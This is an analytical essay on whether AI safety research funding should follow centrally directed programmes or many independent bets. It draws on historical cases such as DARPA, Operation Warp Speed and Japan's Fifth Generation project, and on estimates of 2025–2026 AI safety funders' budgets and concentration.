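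The ARPA model combines a central goal with independent teams. It is named after the American defence research agency founded in 1958, now called DARPA. Programme directors design a programme around a technical goal, choose the projects themselves, and change or stop those that fall behind. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the model suits research with a practical mission and a young technology, in fields where existing institutions are doing a poor job.

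There is little evidence on results. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy*, studied 25 companies that DARPA's energy counterpart funded in 2010. The companies produced more patents than rejected applicants and other comparable startups did. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not clearly better than the other startups. Because the agency selected the companies it funded, its directors may have been good at choosing companies, managing them, or both.

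### Parallel routes to one goal

A central body can set the goal without committing to one way of reaching it. The economist Richard Nelson developed this idea at RAND, first for the US Air Force and then in a 1961 journal article. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that a developer should often pursue several competing designs through the early, cheap stages and choose between them later. This works best when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

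Suppose a developer has five possible routes, each with an independent one-in-three chance of working, and full development of any route costs 100. If the developer picks one route and develops it, the chance of success is 33%. If a prototype costs 4 and shows whether a route works, the developer can build all five prototypes for 20, and the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. The developer then pays the 100 only if there is a working route, so the average total is 107. Prototyping therefore raises the chance of success from 33% to 87% for 7% more money. If each prototype cost 50, the average total would be 337.

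The developer could also test the routes one at a time and stop at the first that works. This needs 2.6 prototypes on average instead of 5, but might take five times as long. Testing two first, and the other three only if both fail, needs 3.3 on average, so using just two rounds achieves most of the saving. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) used a fuller model and similarly found that combining parallel and successive trials raised profits, but that going beyond two rounds added little.

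The benefit of pursuing several routes depends on their failing for different reasons. Suppose all five rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a two-in-three chance of working if it is true. Each route still has a one-in-three chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 87% to just under 50%. Adding a sixth route that relies on the same assumption would barely raise that chance.

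RAND described Nelson's model as an initial attempt. A planner can't use the model to work out the odds, and it covers only routes that somebody has listed. Nelson (1959) wrote elsewhere that technological advances are so hard to predict that many important inventions still came from small workshops. Established companies had failed to see the potential of radio and the jet engine, so new companies had to develop them.

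### Two successes and a failure

Operation Warp Speed, which the American government set up in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, followed this logic closely. It backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. The goal was easy to test, because a trial would show whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. American regulators authorised two messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020 and a third vaccine, of another type, in February 2021. They authorised a fourth in July 2022 and never authorised the other two.

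That fourth vaccine was one of the two protein-based candidates, which used a more established technology than messenger RNA. If the programme had backed only those two, the country might have waited 19 months longer for its first vaccine. Backing six made sense because the money lost on several failures would be small compared with the harm from even a few more weeks of the pandemic.

Central direction deserves only part of the credit. Companies were already testing vaccines before the programme began, and Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, took a large advance order from the programme but no development money. The messenger RNA vaccines also depended on decades of exploratory work. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for her part in that work, repeatedly failed to win grants for it in the 1990s.

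The Human Genome Project had an even clearer goal, to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA with fewer than one error in 10,000. It ran from 1990 to 2003 and finished two years early, within its $3 billion budget. The work was easy to divide. About 20 centres in six countries read different stretches of DNA, which avoided duplication.

Competition still mattered. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years by a faster method, which broke the whole genome into fragments and used computers to reassemble them. The public project then brought its deadline forward. But Celera used the public project's data, so its progress doesn't show that a company could have done the job alone.

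Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was less successful. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 to build computers that could reason, translate and understand speech. It spent more than 50 billion yen over about ten years, mostly on a single approach, logic programming on specially built parallel machines. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special hardware found almost no market. Later advances in translation and speech came mainly from systems that learn from data.

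The project had no simple test of progress toward a machine that could reason, so researchers could meet their engineering targets without getting closer to one. It also committed to its main approach before anyone knew whether that approach would work. A more varied portfolio might not have succeeded by 1992 either, because the computers of the time were too slow for many of the methods that work now, but it would have given Japan more experience with the alternatives.

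The Manhattan Project is often cited as the model of a directed programme, but it also pursued several routes to a bomb at once. It enriched uranium by three methods and produced plutonium as well. When its first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, the project switched to a design that a small group had been studying since 1943.

These cases can show how a programme worked, but not how often central direction succeeds. People remember the programmes that achieved something extraordinary or failed expensively, and nobody has a complete list of attempts. Ten famous successes could therefore come from a method that works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Independent research has its own selection problem, since scientists who ignored their reviewers and found nothing are much less well known than Capecchi.

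### Conditions that favour each approach

Although the evidence can't give a general success rate, it does suggest when each approach has the advantage.

| Condition | Favours a directed programme | Favours an exploratory portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A test can show whether the programme has reached it | Researchers are still working out which questions matter |
| Route | Planners can recognise the good routes | The best route may look unlike past work |
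| Cost | Nothing useful happens below a large minimum | Small projects can produce results |
| Deadline | Close | Distant enough for slow or surprising work to pay off |
| Duplication | Teams would repeat the same work at great expense | Attempts are cheap and fail for different reasons |

Central planners need a testable goal so that they know when to stop a project or move its money. Without one, they can mistake activity for progress, as in the Japanese project. The goal must also be the right one, because a programme may improve a score without helping to solve the problem the score was supposed to measure. In a directed programme, all the teams repeat that mistake.

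Planners' ability to recognise a good route corresponds to how far reviewers can see in Avin's model. Central selection did at least as well as any other rule when reviewers had perfect foresight, but worse than chance when they could see only two or three steps ahead. Real planners are somewhere in between, and they see further in a field like DNA sequencing, where the basic technique already worked in 1990, than in one where nobody has yet solved a small version of the problem.

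In Sakamoto's simulations, scientists in a closed field with equal basic grants found the most in the short term when 60% to 80% of the money went to the best recent performers. Over a longer period, the best share was 20% to 40%, because scientists working in unpromising areas had time to find promising new ones. A funder who needs results soon should therefore put more money into routes that already look good, although the model doesn't show how many real years count as "soon".

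Large minimum costs call for a central decision about where to concentrate money, but not necessarily for central control of the research. Astronomers can share one telescope and choose their own targets. The value of duplication depends on what the extra projects add. If 20 centres had each sequenced the same DNA, 19 would have added little beyond a check on errors. Six vaccine projects also overlapped heavily in purpose, but each made it more likely that at least one would succeed.

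The conditions often conflict. A problem can have a close deadline and no known route to a solution. Waiting for independent researchers to find a route may then take too long, and a single central plan will probably follow the wrong one. Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project both dealt with this by fixing the goal and paying for several routes at once. A funder can do this only if it can afford the extra routes and can tell in time which of them are working.

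## Should AI safety money follow one plan or many independent bets?

AI safety meets some of the conditions for central direction and some for exploration. The deadline may be close, but researchers disagree about what the problem is and which approaches could solve it. In practice, a few large funders choose most of the projects.

### Who pays for the work

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates as of 1 November. Many are guesses based on public information, and some money appears twice because one funder passed it on through another.

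| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 | Yes |
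| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million | 2 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 1 | No |
| Five smaller funders | At least $17 million | $53 million | 8 | Four of the five |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, down from about 72% of the 2025 total. The sum of the squares of the funders' shares, a standard measure of concentration, is 0.33 for 2026, which is what three equally large funders would produce. The six funders that take general applications together expect to give $142 million, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls on some subjects, but it finds most of its grants through its own research.

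The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and would supply about 13% of the 2026 funding. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Future funding could depend much more on the value of AI companies. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donating a tenth of that each year would provide nearly $40 billion for all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed the total that the funders in the table expect to give this year.

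Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. A fall in share prices could force many safety organisations to cut staff at once. One advantage of the link is that money would be most plentiful when AI companies are doing well, which is probably when AI is advancing fastest. But the link gives donors a financial reason to oppose rules that would hurt the companies. Some funders try to avoid this conflict. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI safety companies and by default gives the shares to a malaria charity.

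### The case for choosing projects centrally

An open call attracts only projects that somebody wants to run. The applicant has to notice a gap, design a project to fill it and be able to lead the work. Few people can do all three, so important work may never be proposed.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which began in September 2026, instead starts with a list of organisations that the funder would like to exist. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and medicine has trial regulators, but AI had almost nothing similar until recently. Coefficient Giving looks for founders to start the organisations on its list, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million depending on the stage. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that for many of its best grants, there was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or helped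 to build the organisation.

Other groups let one person propose a project and another lead it. In *The Launch Sequence*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, publishes plans for projects that companies have too little commercial reason to pursue. Anyone can send IFP a pitch of 200 to 400 words, even if they don't expect to lead the project. IFP's staff turn the chosen pitches into detailed plans, introduce the authors to funders and help find a leader.

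Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, does more of the searching itself. It wants to hire three to seven people who will start from a risk, work out why nobody is dealing with it and help create an organisation that will (*Field Strategist*, job description). In February its founder, Miyazono, had a list of about 20 challenges but was still recruiting and raising money (*Atlas Computing updates*, 2026), so it's too early to judge the results.

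A close deadline strengthens the case for this kind of work. An independent researcher might need a year to notice a gap and another to raise money and hire people. A large funder that has already identified the gap can pay for a whole organisation at once. Coefficient Giving recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

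### ARIA's change of course

Central direction also helps when pieces of work must fit together. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It aims to produce mathematical proofs that software and control systems designed by AI are safe. The proofs require a language for describing systems such as power grids, software that checks proofs written in that language, and tools that let people review the assumptions. If independent teams each chose their own language, one team's proof checker might not work with another team's models.

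ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, had three parts. Some teams would build the mathematical tools, one organisation would train specialised AI to use them, and others would apply the results to real systems. ARIA intended to fund the AI training through a single £18 million award. It hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check each action against a safety specification.

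In November 2025, close to the application deadline, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He expected that they would soon be able to do much of what the specialised AI was meant to do. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than at the start, and he thought ARIA would probably select nobody. When he told two colleagues, one suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

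Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director. Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools and drops the aim of winning international agreement on gatekeepers, which Ammann considers less likely to come in time. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled a second round of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity because AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

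A directed programme can evidently change course quickly. One director, with the agreement of a few colleagues, moved nearly a third of the budget, which a group of independent grantees could hardly have done. ARIA had also saved its largest award for a second phase, so it still had that money when the plan changed. But the original plan depended on a forecast of AI progress that turned out wrong in less than two years. The tools still depend on one mathematical approach, category theory, which studies how structures combine. If that approach proves unsuitable, many of them could fail at once. The programme ends in late 2027, and its change of course doesn't show whether the new plan will work.

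ARIA's newer funding is less centralised. The agency set the goal of verifying security-critical systems but lets applicants propose which systems to verify and how. It accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter.

### The case for many bets

Uncertainty about what future AI will look like is an argument for funding research based on different assumptions. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) identifies several questions on which researchers differ. Experiments on present systems should be useful if future AI resembles them, but theory may matter more if it doesn't. Researchers also disagree about whether to write down what an AI should do or let it learn from people, and whether to build it as one system or as many parts that check one another.

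Krakovna concludes in a post that a line of research can be worth funding because it covers a reasonable assumption that nobody else is exploring, even if most researchers doubt it. Krakovna also suggests choosing grants by lottery after removing the weak proposals. The post mentions learning from human feedback, which later became a standard way to train chatbots, but not language models, which became the centre of AI research within a few years. A funder who had covered every assumption on Krakovna's list could still have missed language models, which is a reason to accept proposals that don't fit any list.

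A dominant funder's mistakes can also affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to recognise that better AI had made technical safety research more productive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for such research, but it had raised only about $30 million in total, so it could make up for only part of the delay. Coefficient Giving then caught up, raising its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

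Coefficient Giving also says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's marginal AI safety grants. Some conservative policy groups, for example, are a poor fit for that funder, and other groups want most of their money to come from elsewhere so that they don't depend on one donor. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors to advise when it gave this estimate, and it doesn't publish the calculation. Its reasons are still plausible, particularly for policy work, where the source of a group's money affects who will listen to it.

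Small open funds look for people larger funders have never heard of. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, an average of about $43,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects that many of its best grants will be for projects it wouldn't have thought to request. The launch announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. The fund expects most grants to achieve little and a few to do enough good to justify the rest.

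The training programme MATS may be an example of such a success. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains around 100 at a time. But the largest funder in the field made that grant, so the example supports small early bets more than it supports having many funders. Berger also chose the example after it had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such grants work.

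More organisations could also give more people a chance to contribute. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, mariushobbhahn (2023), who had started the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable candidates as jobs. The guess came from impressions of hiring rounds, and the post acknowledges its author's bias. The post's better argument is that nobody can reliably predict who will do the best work, so spreading opportunities more widely has little downside if the extra people would otherwise not work on AI safety. The downside is greater if they need time from the field's few experienced mentors.

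### How independent are the bets?

Funding many projects gives little protection if they all depend on the same view of AI. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, each with a 4% chance of a major success if the view behind it is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each view has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others.

| Grants | Views they depend on | Chance of at least one major success |
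|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 49% |
| 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 68% |
| 100 | 4 | 79% |

Doubling the number of grants barely helps, but splitting the same 100 grants between two views raises the chance of success by 19 percentage points. The gain from splitting them would be smaller if the funder had good reason to trust one view more.

Coefficient Giving made 232 grants in 2025, according to Manifund's count. Berger writes that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and he warns his staff against treating grantees like subcontractors who carry out the funder's plan. But the same leaders hire the grantmakers and set their budgets, so the grants probably share many assumptions.

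Different funders aren't fully independent of each other. Moskovitz paid for 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and also gave to Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund, is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Coefficient Giving, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both advise Schmidt Sciences on AI safety grants.

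To avoid blind spots, it matters more that funding decisions draw on independent judgements than that the money comes from separate sources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both use the S-Process. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that evaluators each rank the projects, and funders decide how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost. One donor can therefore pay for several people's choices. The results can also surprise the organisers, as when the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2 million to $4 million through a track for freedom-related projects but recommended $31 million.

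A new donor who follows Coefficient Giving's advice adds money but little independent judgement. An extra $10 million would raise Coefficient Giving's expected AI spending by 1%, but would more than triple the budget of the Transformative AI Fund. The smaller fund has one full-time grantmaker, so it would have trouble spending the money well. But a donor who wants the field to consider more possibilities can have far more effect by giving outside Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

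### Harmful projects and scarce evaluators

More funders also make it more likely that somebody will fund a harmful project. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large grant in its early years, and OpenAI became a leading developer of the technology that safety funders worry about. Most projects can't do harm on that scale, but a safety organisation might publish methods that make AI more capable, and a clumsy campaign might turn officials against useful rules.

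Suppose ten funders judge each project independently. The table shows what happens if a project needs one funder's approval and if it needs two.

| Project | Chance that each funder approves | At least one approves | At least two approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5% | 40% | 9% |
| Good but unusual | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| Good and easy to recognise | 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring a second approval stops most of the harmful projects and almost none of the obviously good ones, but it also stops many of the unusual projects that independent funders are supposed to find. Funders can block fewer of these unusual projects by requiring a second approval only when a project could plausibly do serious harm.

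The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something similar in 2026, asking nine outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The organisations could not veto a grant, though the organisers had earlier suggested they could. The chief executive of the company that runs the fund's grant rounds later said the year's process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some recommended projects never received money. A check on harmful grants therefore needs clear rules before the round begins.

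Open funding also takes a lot of evaluators' time. A new platform, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33. If an evaluator spent two hours on each application, the round would take about seven months of full-time work. Distributing $1 billion this way would take 580 person-years, and Coefficient Giving has 75 staff. Larger grants would reduce the burden, but the field's largest funder could not spend most of its budget through $30,000 grants.

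Central direction doesn't avoid the shortage. Berger writes that helping to start a new organisation at first takes far more work per dollar than expanding an existing one. The departing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also had reasons to doubt that hiring more evaluators would be enough. In their closing announcement, they argue that the field most needs people who notice important ideas that others have missed. Full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work, so the fund relied mainly on part-time grantmakers who also did research or ran organisations.

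A large funder could use the same approach without giving up its own programmes. Around 40 people can make quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. With 5% of its expected AI spending, Coefficient Giving could give 100 people grantmaking budgets of $500,000 each. It could choose people who disagree with its staff, let them fund projects without its approval unless someone raised a serious risk of harm, and renew their budgets based on their results.

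The rest of the money could still fund directed work whose success can be tested. A secure internet connection with a machine-checked proof suits a central programme because other people can check the proof and attack the system. Making an AI's values safe is a much less suitable goal for such a programme while researchers disagree about what would count as success. For that problem, a funder has more reason to support competing approaches and to let people outside its staff choose some of them.

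### Testing the two approaches

Existing evaluations give little evidence about which approach works better. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* reports that the organisation evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it when making recommendations. Townsend, who evaluated Longview's fund the same year, could not tell which of the two funds did more good per dollar.

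MATS reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety. But it admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of those admitted might have entered the field anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected would be more informative.

Funders' own accounts also don't show whether directed or open grants work better. Coefficient Giving says that creating organisations can bring larger benefits in the long run, and the Transformative AI Fund says that open applications find projects it would have missed. Both could be right, but neither account compares the results of the two methods.

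A funder could run a comparison in four steps:

1. Draw up a list of research problems and randomly assign half of them to staff, who design projects and recruit leaders. Invite open applications on the other half.
2. Give both halves the same budget, including the cost of staff time, and set aside extra money for applicants whose ideas aren't on the list.
3. Decide in advance what counts as success, such as whether AI companies or government testers use the results.
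4. After two or three years, ask reviewers who don't know how each project began to judge its benefits and any harm.

If 20% of projects succeeded under one method and 10% under the other, the funder would need about 200 projects under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant size, the 400 projects would cost about $17 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year. The trial would actually need somewhat more projects, because projects on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. It couldn't test grants as large as the one to Resolution, because there are too few of them.

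The results might arrive too late if powerful AI is only a few years away. An easier first step would be to record, for every new grant, who proposed the project, which assumptions it depends on and how likely the grantmaker thinks it is to succeed. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, and its staff could probably still reconstruct who proposed each one.
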